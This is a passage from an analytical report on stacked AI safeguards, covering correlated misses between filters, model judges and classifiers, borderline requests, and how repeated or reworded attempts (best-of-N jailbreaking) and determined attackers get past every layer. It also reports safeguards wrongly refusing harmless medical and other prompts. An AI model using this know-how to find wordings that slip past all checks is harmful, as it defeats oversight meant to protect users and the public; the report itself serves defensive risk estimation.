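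The contrast between rules and judges held when the models changed. In a rerun with fixed versions, pairs of judges were again worth little more than one layer (1.20 to 1.37, counting reviews as misses), and the rules plus a judge were worth about two (1.88 to 2.18). Individual miss rates were much less stable, which is a problem for any bound built from them. Counting reviews as catches, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions in the rerun, where Sonnet 5 had missed 95. Companies also may not know which model produced their figures. In the main run, Yang requested Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and usually only the log of each call showed the substitution.

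For accidental sources, the largest uncertainty is whether the test actions resemble real accidents. People and language models wrote them as examples of known dangers, such as stolen data, exposed passwords and destructive commands. In a real accident, an office manager might ask an agent to clear out old customer records without realising that the command will also delete current ones. Rules written to catch attacks may miss such requests more often than they missed the test cases. The judges may also all miss the same requests, since nothing in the wording suggests harm. Yang's data can't show whether either happens.

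The study also covers only two kinds of layer, and neither is a probe or a classifier trained specifically to detect harm. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits the idea that combining different mechanisms helps, but they measured these correlations on exchanges written by people trying to break the system.

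### Whether judges from different developers help

Yang tested whether choosing two chat models from different companies reduces the misses they share, using a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on two of the three collections. Pairing it with each of the other judges was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, no better than pairing two Claude models. Pairing it with the rules was equivalent to 1.83 layers.

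Larger studies of language models had already found that switching to a model from another developer helps little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second, after allowing for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies.

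These percentages can't be used to estimate a stack's risk, which depends on how often both layers are wrong. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two safeguards that only allow or block will always do so when both miss a harmful request, because the only way to miss it is to allow it.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) explains why the raw rate of agreement between two judges is also misleading. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In Yang's data, with reviews counted as catches, Haiku and Opus agreed on 89% of the dangerous actions, compared with the 81% that independence predicts. That 8-point gap corresponds to nearly five times the expected number of joint misses. Goel and colleagues built a measure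 that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that model judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge that closely resembles the model it protects might therefore approve some of that model's bad answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items on which they had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of judges and φ̄ their average correlation:

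effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

The nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. This figure measures how much information an average of the votes contains, whereas Yang's equivalent layers measure how often all the judges fail together. Yang's formula would give about 2.6 layers for the same panel.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independence predicts fewer than one. Worst-case dependence, in which every judge is wrong whenever the best judge is, would have predicted 282, more than five times too many. Although the judges' errors were strongly correlated, having nine judges gave many chances for at least one to be right.

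Errors correlate even more strongly on some other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. Both studies measured errors in numerical estimates, so their correlations aren't directly comparable with those for misses.

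The most recent results for leading models are no more encouraging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety preferences, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. With those figures, two judges would err together on about 21% of pairs, 2.5 times the 8.4% expected under independence. This ratio is lower despite the slightly higher correlation because judges that err so often would frequently err together even if their errors were independent.

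Using the same model for two layers is probably the worst arrangement. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the dependence, but choosing one from a different company did not detectably reduce it further. These were failures to follow task requirements, not missed harmful requests, but a company that counts one model run under two prompts as two layers should expect a similar problem.

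It is less clear what makes two models fail differently. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found that small image classifiers built with similar algorithms shared more errors than those built with different ones, while errors were correlated more widely among language models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to pick dissimilar models without access to their internals. They compared 38 models' written answers by how well a compression program could shorten two answers together, after removing the effect of character frequency. Their index of shared failure, which is zero at the level expected by chance, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and still 0.086 for the least similar. It barely varied with how much the answers differed in meaning.

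Adding a weaker model can sometimes reduce joint misses more than adding a second strong one. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. In the 400 cases, the leading models were wrong 11% of the time on average and the small ones 34%. If those errors were misses in a stack where either layer can block, adding a second leading model would cut the joint miss rate from 11% to about 5.3%, while adding a small model would cut it to about 4.8%. Assuming worst-case dependence gives a joint miss rate of 11% for both stacks, so that assumption can't help a company choose between them. The small model would probably also block many more harmless requests.

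## Borderline requests on which layers and people disagree

Most test cases in these studies had a clear right answer, but accidental harm is more likely to come from requests near the border of a safety policy, because people who mean no harm rarely ask for anything plainly dangerous. They ask how soon they can take a second dose, which cleaning products they can mix, or how to test whether a router has a known weakness. Whether an answer would do harm depends on details the request leaves out, such as what else the person has taken or who owns the router.

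### Why layers err together at the border

A layer that reads only the text can't recover those details, and neither can a second layer reading the same text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes two prompts that ask for the same information, one worded neutrally and the other in a way that suggests bad intent. A model trained to refuse bad intent may answer the first in full and refuse the second outright. The paper calls this training especially inflexible for biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be fine but a detailed one dangerous.

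A probe has a similar problem. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) compared how two models internally represent harmless virology questions and questions about hazardous biology, and found that 43% of the harmless questions fell inside the region that holds 90% of the hazardous ones. After ordinary refusal training, the models refused both kinds equally often at the same position in that region. A different training method kept refusals of hazardous questions as high as 100%, but cut refusals of the harmless questions nearest to them to about a third. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the training rather than the questions.

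Layers may also learn from similar labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety classifiers trained on more than a million examples. Several Qwen language models voted on the preliminary labels for those examples. If those models share a blind spot, the classifiers could learn it, and a service that puts one of them in front of a Qwen model might then have the same blind spot in both layers.

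The third cause is a vague policy. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had six models label real ChatGPT conversations, first with a one-paragraph definition of each kind of harm and then with a detailed policy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47 of every 1,000 conversations with the short definition, and in 1.5 of every 1,000 with the detailed policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) also found that detailed rules made models' decisions more alike, particularly on borderline content. When a definition leaves a case open, each model relies on its training, so models with similar training are likely to decide the case the same way. A detailed policy has its own risk, because one bad ruling in it can cause errors in every layer that uses the policy.

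### Three causes that give similar numbers

When two layers both allow a request labelled harmful, the request may be hard to judge, the layers may have learned the same mistake, or the label may be wrong. These causes can look very similar, as invented figures illustrate.

Suppose 90% of harmful requests are clear and each of two layers misses 1% of them. The other 10% are borderline, and each layer misses half of them. Within each group, the layers miss requests independently. Each layer then misses 5.9% of harmful requests overall. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.35%, but the true rate is 2.5%, and the correlation between the layers' misses (φ) is 0.39. Borderline requests cause almost all of this correlation, even though the layers disagree on half of them.

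Suppose instead that 5% of the requests labelled harmful are really harmless, and both layers rightly allow them. The layers are independent on the other 95%, and each misses 5% of those. In the test, each layer will appear to miss 9.75% of all the requests, and both will appear to miss the same 5.2%, which gives a φ of 0.49. Yang's figures for Haiku and Opus were very similar, at 10.5% each and 5.2% jointly.

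The same figures would result if the 5% really were harmful and both layers had learned to allow them from the same mistaken training labels. If the test labels came from that source too, these requests would be marked as safe and left out of the count. The layers would appear independent, each missing 5%, and the analyst would put the joint miss rate at 0.25% when it was about twenty times as high.

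Reviewers who haven't seen the original labels can show which ones are in dispute. Finding out whether layers miss the same actions because those actions are hard or because the layers were trained on the same labels requires a layer built in some other way. Yang's rules are the nearest thing available, and they caught at least 22 of the 29 dangerous actions that Haiku and Opus both missed, so those 22 were evidently not hard for every kind of layer. But the project that developed the rules also produced most of the test actions, so the rules and the labels may apply a stricter standard than the judges do.

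### How often people and models disagree

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, selected prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, whose average probability of harm across three classifiers was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then labelled them without seeing the original labels. The students' labels differed from the dataset's on 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% going from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Agreement among the students was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). They agreed most often on the clearest cases.

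About 70% of these prompts were adversarial, so the results apply imperfectly to accidental sources. The students reclassified 18.7% of the adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others.

People disagree even when they apply the same detailed policy. When three people applied Berlin and Swanda's policy on non-violent crime to a set of test conversations, they were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000, compared with 84 for three leading models. Some of the human disagreement came from mistakes, such as filing a conversation under a neighbouring category. The leading models' remaining disagreements on real conversations were mostly over ambiguous cases. A person could settle these only by deciding beforehand how suspicious to be of the user, which amounts to guessing which threat population sent the request.

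In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish annotators' mistakes from unclear policies and differences in values. They studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated. Some raters mistakenly marked a safe answer as unsafe because the user's question was harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, a case the policy didn't cover. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters as a group called the answer unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less called it safe. Any two of the five language models in the study gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of test answers about drugs and weapons.

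Models and people tend to find the same cases hard. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) asked both to choose the more offensive of two posts. Models made the same choice as a person 84% to 97% of the time on the clearest pairs and 49% to 60% on the closest, where guessing would give 50%. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which written rules a computer could check automatically. An Opus model reversed its verdict on 33% of borderline rules when the wording changed slightly, compared with 5% of the control cases. If safeguards vary as much as this, they will seldom miss exactly the same borderline requests.

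It is also less clear what counts as a miss when a request is borderline. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose status depends on the policy. The largest version scored 91.4 out of 100 on one set of prompts when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. On another set, the scores were 68.9 and 82.8, respectively. Some datasets label borderline prompts as safe, possibly because their makers expect the model to answer them safely. A prompt classifier that lets such a prompt through has not missed anything if the model does answer it safely.

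Answers can also fall between harmful and harmless. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology research prompts. Nine of them refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial help, which a yes-or-no label can't record, on at least 10%.

### How much of the coupling is difficulty

For each pair of judges, Yang scored an action's difficulty by the share of other layers that missed it, then calculated how much of the pair's excess joint misses this score explained. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 53.9% of the excess if reviews counted as catches and 61.8% if they counted as misses. Including the rules in the score lowered these shares to 31.8% and 48.1%, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions judges find hard.

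Yang concludes that the data can't determine the share, and warns against treating the unexplained part as proof of a common mechanism. The explained part is also doubtful. If every judge allows an action because its label is wrong, or because they all learned the same mistake, this method scores the action as difficult, so even the 61.8% may include both of these other causes.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's figure also depended on the model, falling from 71% around one to 34% around another that refused more readily. In their study, an automatic grader judged each response five times. Where its votes split, a human annotator agreed with the majority only 56% of the time, no better than chance. Using the annotator's labels changed 213 verdicts but lowered the correlation between two runs of the same attack only from 0.620 to 0.594. Disputed labels therefore explained little of the correlation in this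 study, though they may matter more for requests that nobody has disguised.

Tests often exclude borderline requests before anyone measures coupling. An independent annotator disagreed with the labels of 31 of the 224 source cases for Yang's cloud and infrastructure collection, and its developers discarded all 31. Yang also left the 180 actions labelled "warn" out of both the miss and false-alarm rates. In the first invented example, dropping the borderline tenth of requests would leave each layer with a 1% miss rate and the two together with a joint miss rate of 0.01%. The joint miss rate is about 250 times higher when the borderline requests are included.

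A study that included intermediate-risk questions found much weaker protection on them than on the highest-risk ones. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions to five chatbots 100 times each, through both the public apps and developers' programming interfaces, which may lack the apps' extra safeguards. Thirteen clinicians had graded the questions by risk. The chatbots answered the highest-risk questions directly 24.8% of the time through the programming interfaces and 4.6% of the time in the apps. One risk level down, they did so 80.1% and 48.4% of the time.

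If the extra safeguards account for the whole difference, they let through 19% of the direct answers at the highest level and 60% at the next. Both the models and the safeguards do worse on the less extreme questions, so pooling the two levels would make their misses look linked. But some questions asked only for public-health statistics, and a direct answer to those isn't necessarily a miss.

### Refusing harmless requests

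The same ambiguity makes layers refuse requests they should answer. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Anthropic's model refused routine diagnosis cases and questions from medical board exams. The study could not identify which safeguard caused the refusals.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how seven layers' wrongful refusals overlap, using 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When they tested each layer separately around the same model, wrongful refusal rates ranged from 8% to 39%. In total, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one layer. That figure would have been 81% if the layers' refusals had been independent, and 39%, the highest single rate, if they had overlapped as much as possible.

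Part of this overlap arises because each layer's rate includes the model's own refusals. The unprotected model refused 8 of the 100 prompts. If the same eight prompts are in all seven rates, counting them only once lowers the independence figure from 81% to about 68%, which would account for more than half of the apparent overlap.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven layers together, the stack refused 83% of the prompts. These included all 60 prompts that at least one layer had refused on its own, and 23 that none had. Coupling can't explain those 23, because it affects only how the layers' separate refusals overlap.

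The extra refusals arose because two of the layers change what the model does. One adds an instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse. The other replaces the prompt with several copies, each with some characters altered, and takes a majority vote over the results. Together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. The probes were also reading activations that the other layers had changed. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, 90% were refused by at least one layer when each was tested alone, while the assembled stack refused 398.

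Rules and classifiers that only allow or block would not interact in this way. When layers rewrite prompts or instructions, no assumption about overlap can replace a test of the assembled system. This is also true for misses, since the assembled stack let more attacks through than the separate results predicted.

### What to assume for borderline requests

For harmful borderline requests, worst-case dependence is the better default until someone has tested the assembled stack on them. If two layers each miss half of these requests, the stack misses 50% in the worst case and 25% under independence, so assuming the worst case is only slightly too cautious if the layers turn out to be independent. The gap grows with the number of layers. With five layers that each miss half, the worst case is still 50% but independence gives about 3%, so testing the stack directly becomes much more valuable.

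In the first invented example, assuming the worst case for borderline requests and independence for clear ones gives a joint miss rate of 5.0%. Assuming the worst case for both gives 5.9%. Almost all of the estimate comes from the tenth of requests that are borderline, so the analyst would gain most by testing the overlap there.

No dependence assumption can settle a disputed label. An analyst can calculate the joint miss rate with and without the disputed cases, much as Yang did for reviews. Suppose a test contains 900 clearly harmful requests and 100 disputed ones, and 5 of the first group and 40 of the second get past every layer. The joint miss rate is 4.5% if all the disputed requests count as harmful and 0.6% if none do. The difference is the part of the estimate that depends on the policy rather than the safeguards.

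It is better to divide each population's requests into clear and borderline ones, with separate miss rates for each, than to treat borderline requests as a fourth population. All three populations can send borderline requests, and the right label can depend on the sender, as it does for penetration testing. Dividing the requests this way can lower the worst-case bound but never raise it, by the same averaging argument used for populations.

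People outside the stack should sort requests into clear and borderline. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found online comments that a model was confident about even though human raters split about evenly. An analyst who counted requests as borderline only when the layers were unsure would put such cases in the clear group, including any harmful request that every layer had confidently allowed.

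## Repeating and rewording a request as a weak form of search

All the miss rates so far are for a single request, but a casual misuser may try several times, and only one of those tries has to get past every layer. Casual misusers therefore fall between accidental sources, who mostly ask once, and determined attackers, who use each refusal to work out what to change next. Repeating and rewording a request is a weak form of search, which covers more possibilities than a single request but isn't guided towards the gaps in the stack.

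If each try gets through the whole stack with probability q, independently of the other tries, all N tries fail with probability (1 − q)^N. Therefore:

success within N tries = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 3% in three tries, 10% in ten and 63% in 100. Researchers who test models with repeated tries call the method best-of-N sampling.

### Three services with the same average

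The formula describes one request with one value of q. A service receives many different requests, and the average q across them doesn't determine how many will eventually pass.

Suppose three services each let through 1% of tries on average. In the first, every harmful request has a 1% chance of passing on each try. In the second, 1% of requests always pass and the rest never do. In the third, the chance q that a try passes varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for probabilities. Its shape is set by two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average is 1%, but about half of the requests would pass less than once in 10,000 tries, while roughly 2% would pass more than once in ten.

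| Tries | Same q for every request | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% always pass, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% | 1% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, prove the formula behind the Beta column, in which Γ is the gamma function:

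chance that all N tries fail = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N))

A simpler rule gives the same result. After j refusals of a request, the chance that the next try passes is α/(α + β + j). In the third service this is 1% on the first try, 0.5% after ten refusals and about 0.09% after 100. The chance falls because the requests that pass easily have already passed and those that remain are mostly unlikely to pass, not because the safeguards have changed.

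For two tries, the effect of this variation has a simple form, in which q̄ is the average q:

success within two tries = 2q̄ − q̄² − variance of q

Eckhardt and Lee's formula for the chance that two programs fail together adds this variance instead of subtracting it. Variation in difficulty therefore makes two layers more likely to miss the same request, but makes a second try less likely to succeed where the first one failed. For a given average q, the chance that a single try passes, success within N tries is most likely when every request has the same q, because 1 − (1 − q)^N rises less and less as q increases. It is least likely when each request either always passes or never does. An analyst who knows only that 1% of single tries pass can say that between 1% and 63% of requests will pass within 100 tries.

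Variation can also reverse the ranking of two stacks. A stack that lets the same 1% of requests through every time fails twice as often on a single try as one with a q of 0.5% for every request, but it does better with three or more tries. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two attack methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where the method that did worse on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth.

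### Coupling within a try and coupling across tries

A person who keeps trying needs only one try that every layer misses. Two kinds of coupling affect how soon that happens. One is coupling between layers within a single try, which the earlier sections measured. The other is coupling across tries, which means that a request that failed once tends to fail again.

The table covers two layers, each of which misses 10% of tries and can block a request on its own. A layer's misses are "fresh" if it has a new 10% chance of missing on every try, and "stable" if it always misses the same 10% of requests.

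| Layers' misses | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, both fresh | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Independent, one fresh and one stable | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Independent, both stable | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Total overlap, fresh | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| Total overlap, stable | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Under worst-case dependence, one try has a 10% chance of success, but ten tries have a 65% chance of at least one success. An analyst's cautious estimate that 10% of casual misusers succeed could therefore be too low by a factor of six or more.

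The 65% figure holds only if each try gives the layers a new chance to miss. If the layers always give the same result for the same text, sending ten identical copies amounts to one try. The chance of success can also be higher than 65%. If one in ten wordings of every request worked, a person who tried all ten would always succeed, even though only 10% of tries passed. Random rewording is unlikely to cover all ten wordings in ten tries, but a search guided by refusals could come closer.

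With fresh misses, the choice of dependence assumption matters less as the person makes more tries. The chance of getting through at least once is ten times higher under total overlap than under independence for one try, about seven times higher for ten tries and 1.6 times higher for 100. With stable misses, the ratio stays at ten no matter how many times the person tries.

The table's second row shows the value of combining layers of different kinds. The stable layer misses only 10% of requests, so repeated tries can't raise the success rate above 10%. A fresh layer that misses purely at random, at the same rate on every request, can't share a blind spot with another layer, but it gives a persistent person a new chance with each try.

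### Random misses and stable blind spots

Real layers fall between these extremes, depending on what the person changes. A rule filter gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same text, and a classifier usually does too. The protected model normally generates its words partly at random, so its refusals can vary, and a classifier that reads the model's answers then judges a different answer each time. Rewording the request gives every layer new text.

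Most harmful requests get the same kind of response each time they are repeated word for word, at least from small models. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four open models 20 times each, with different random seeds and randomness settings. Depending on the model, the type of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests.

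Twenty refusals in a row don't prove that a request can never pass, because a request with a q of about 14% would still be refused 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Some of the variation between runs also came from the model that graded the answers. The variation was concentrated in a few subjects. Fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed for 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much. Persistence may therefore work best on requests where the policy is vague.

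Changing a request helps an attacker much more than repeating it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made 500 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. On three leading models of the time, varied versions got 3.5 to 22 times as many requests through as identical repeats. Even so, a version that had succeeded once worked only about 20% of the time when resent, so chance played a large part in these successes too.

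Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates these two sources of success by counting new versions of a request separately from repeated answers to the same version. In this model, each version has its own pass rate, which varies around a level set by the request. The first few repeats of one version add about as much to the chance of success as the same number of new versions. Later repeats add less, because a version with a low pass rate keeps it however often someone sends it. A test that only resends identical requests can therefore miss much of the risk from a misuser who rewords them.

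### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that, for many models and over several orders of magnitude, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of N, the number of attempts.

This was puzzling, because for any single request the chance that every try has failed should shrink exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this with the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Each request followed the exponential curve, but a few had such a small q that they kept failing for a very large number of tries, which slowed the average decline. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of requests with q near zero is proportional to q^(b − 1). For a Beta distribution, b equals α. One model, Llama 3 8B, departed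 from the power law because every request eventually passed, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

Feng and colleagues used this relationship to predict the effect of many tries from a few. If a share u of requests has not passed after n tries, then after a larger number N the share is about:

u × (n/N)^α

In the third service, 78% of requests have not passed after 100 tries. Multiplying that share by (100/1,000)^0.1 gives about 62% after 1,000 tries, close to the exact 63%. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed pass rate into 1 − (1 − q)^N gave an average error of 12 points. That simpler method sets q to zero for any request that failed all 100 tries, but a request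 with a q of 0.5% would fail all 100 tries 61% of the time and would almost certainly pass within 1,000.

Two groups disputed the power law in 2026. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found a power law when there was no attack or the attack was weak relative to the model's safety training. Under a strong attack on a weaker model, the share of requests that had not yet passed shrank exponentially with repeated tries. They explain the difference by supposing that a strong attack gives even the hardest request some minimum chance of passing on every try.

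Biroli instead attributes the exponential stretch to the limited size of the test. Once nearly all of 400 requests have passed, the remaining share depends on the hardest one, and a single request always follows the exponential curve. Biroli also found that the exponent rises from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred, so a power law fitted to a small number of tries would predict too few successes at a large number. When Biroli fitted curves to at most 100 versions of each request and extended them to 10,000, the new curve misestimated the share that had not passed by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta curve by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other.

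This dispute matters little for casual misusers because they give up long before the curves diverge. On one of Biroli's two models, both curves were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. For casual misuse, an analyst can try each test request five or ten times and doesn't need to extrapolate.

Errors by the automatic judge matter more, because they accumulate over repeated tries just as successes do. If a judge wrongly marks 0.5% of safe answers as harmful, independently each time, 100 tries will produce at least one false success for 39% of requests. In Biroli's human review, only 14% of the answers that one automatic judge marked as harmful were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having people review every apparent success.

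### How often people try again

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the United Kingdom in mid-2024 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About a quarter said they had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had first refused, often out of curiosity or for fun. The survey didn't establish how often they did this or how many of the requests were harmful.

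Chat logs give a better idea of what follows a particular refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared near-identical risky prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of 13 samples, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

In one sample of persistent users, 41% of follow-ups to a refusal were empty messages, which make the model answer again, and 78% of the rest retried or escalated the request. Together these made up about 87% of follow-ups. In every other sample, empty messages were at most 5.5% of follow-ups, so the tendency to retry varies greatly between groups of users.

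*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) examined how people used chatbots to write stories. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that came after a refusal repeated the refused text within two hours, compared with 8% after an answer. About 36% of the repeats of refused text escaped refusal, whereas models answered about 77% of all sexually explicit or similar prompts in the same collection. The two groups of prompts aren't quite the same, but the gap suggests coupling across tries, because a prompt that has failed once is less likely to pass than an average prompt.

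These logs come from public research collections, whose users include many enthusiasts and testers, and most of the sensitive story prompts would cause little harm if answered. None of the three studies reports how many times people try before they give up. An analyst can still see how much that number matters by supposing that after each refusal a person tries again with probability r. If q stays the same:

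chance of eventual success = q / (1 − (1 − q)r)

Under worst-case dependence in the two-layer example, q is 10%, and the chance of eventual success is 18% when r is 0.5 and 53% when r is 0.9. Under independence, q is 1%, and the chances are 2.0% and 9.2% for the same values of r. A small group of very persistent people can therefore account for much of the harm from casual misuse, even if most people give up at once.

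### Limits on the number of tries

A company can limit N without improving any layer. Offline monitoring, which the earlier calculations left out, matters here because closing an account after a few refused requests prevents later tries.

If q is 1% for each try, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is just under 5%. If q is 10%, a single try has a higher chance than that. An ordinary rate limit, which caps messages per hour or per day, only slows a patient person down. Three tries a day make 90 in a month, which gives a 60% chance of success at a q of 1%. A limit that counts refused harmful requests over months would do more to stop such a person.

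Account bans lower r. If a person never gives up but the company closes the account after one refused try in ten, r is 0.9, the same as for someone who gives up after one refusal in ten. Doubling the chance of a ban to one in five lowers the chance of eventual success from 53% to 36% when q is 10%, and from 9.2% to 4.8% when q is 1%.

Reviewing whole conversations lowers the pass rate, q, on later tries. Suppose a layer that reads the earlier refusals halves q after each one, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on. The chance of at least one success then levels off at about 19%, however many times the person tries, compared with 65% after ten independent tries at 10% each.

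In Deshmukh and colleagues' logs, among people who repeated a refused prompt both in the same conversation and in a new one, the repeats got through 7% and 28% of the time, respectively. The rate may be lower in the same conversation because the model's earlier refusal is still visible there, even if there is no separate review.

Review helps only if the company can connect the tries. When Deshmukh and colleagues matched edited prompts to the earlier prompts they came from, 94.2% of the matches were between different conversations. They also found near-identical prompts under different internet addresses, which they think often came from one person on several networks. A limit per conversation or per address would count many of these tries as first attempts. People can also take a request to another company's chatbot. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health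 support from chatbots, described switching from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals. One company's cap therefore limits the harm its own model does, but not the total number of tries.

Strict limits also affect accidental sources, who may reword a question because they think the chatbot misunderstood it. Someone who asks about painkillers three times could look like a casual misuser. If the company counts every refusal against users, some harmless ones will lose their accounts.

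For casual misusers, a cautious estimate assumes worst-case dependence between layers within each try and as many fresh tries as the limits allow. If a company can reliably stop people after five tries, the chance that at least one gets through in the two-layer example is 41%, compared with 4.9% if the layers are independent. The company could replace both assumptions with a measurement by running the full set of layers on five reworded versions of each test request and counting the requests that get through at least once.

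## Determined attackers and why fixed miss rates stop being a bound

For casual misusers, assuming worst-case dependence gives a cautious estimate because a few reworded tries change the mix of requests only slightly. Determined attackers choose requests that the safeguards tend to miss, which raises the layers' miss rates. A bound calculated from the old rates can be far too low, even if it assumes that the layers' misses overlap completely.

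Suppose that among 10,000 harmful requests in ordinary traffic, layer A misses 100, layer B misses 500, and 10 get past both. The joint miss rate is 0.1%, and under worst-case dependence it would be 1%. An attacker who works out what those 10 requests have in common can send only requests like them. Both layers then miss every request, so the joint miss rate is 100%. The Fréchet bound still holds, but an analyst who keeps using 1% is wrong, because each layer's own miss rate on these requests is 100% and the bound is therefore also 100%.

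*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applied earlier work on paired programs to intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for signs of a break-in. The joint miss rate is still an average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. With accidental sources, those weights depend on what people happen to ask, but Littlewood and Strigini note that the attack population "of course is under the control of attackers". By changing the weights, attackers can raise the joint miss rate even if neither detector gets worse.

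### Counting goals instead of requests

A bound can allow for this kind of search if it counts goals instead of requests. A goal is something harmful that an attacker wants, such as working malware, and there are many ways to word a request for it. Let v be the share of goals for which at least one wording gets past a layer and produces a harmful answer. Any wording that gets past the whole stack also gets past every layer in it, so:

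v for the stack ≤ lowest v of any single layer

This is worst-case dependence with a different kind of miss rate. It holds for layers that only allow or block, but high miss rates no longer mean that the layers' misses must overlap. Two layers might each let through some wording for every goal. If no wording gets past both, though, the stack would stop everything.

Nobody can measure v, since that would mean trying every wording. Testers find only some of the wordings that work, so the rate they measure may be below v, and the lowest of several such rates isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit for the stack.

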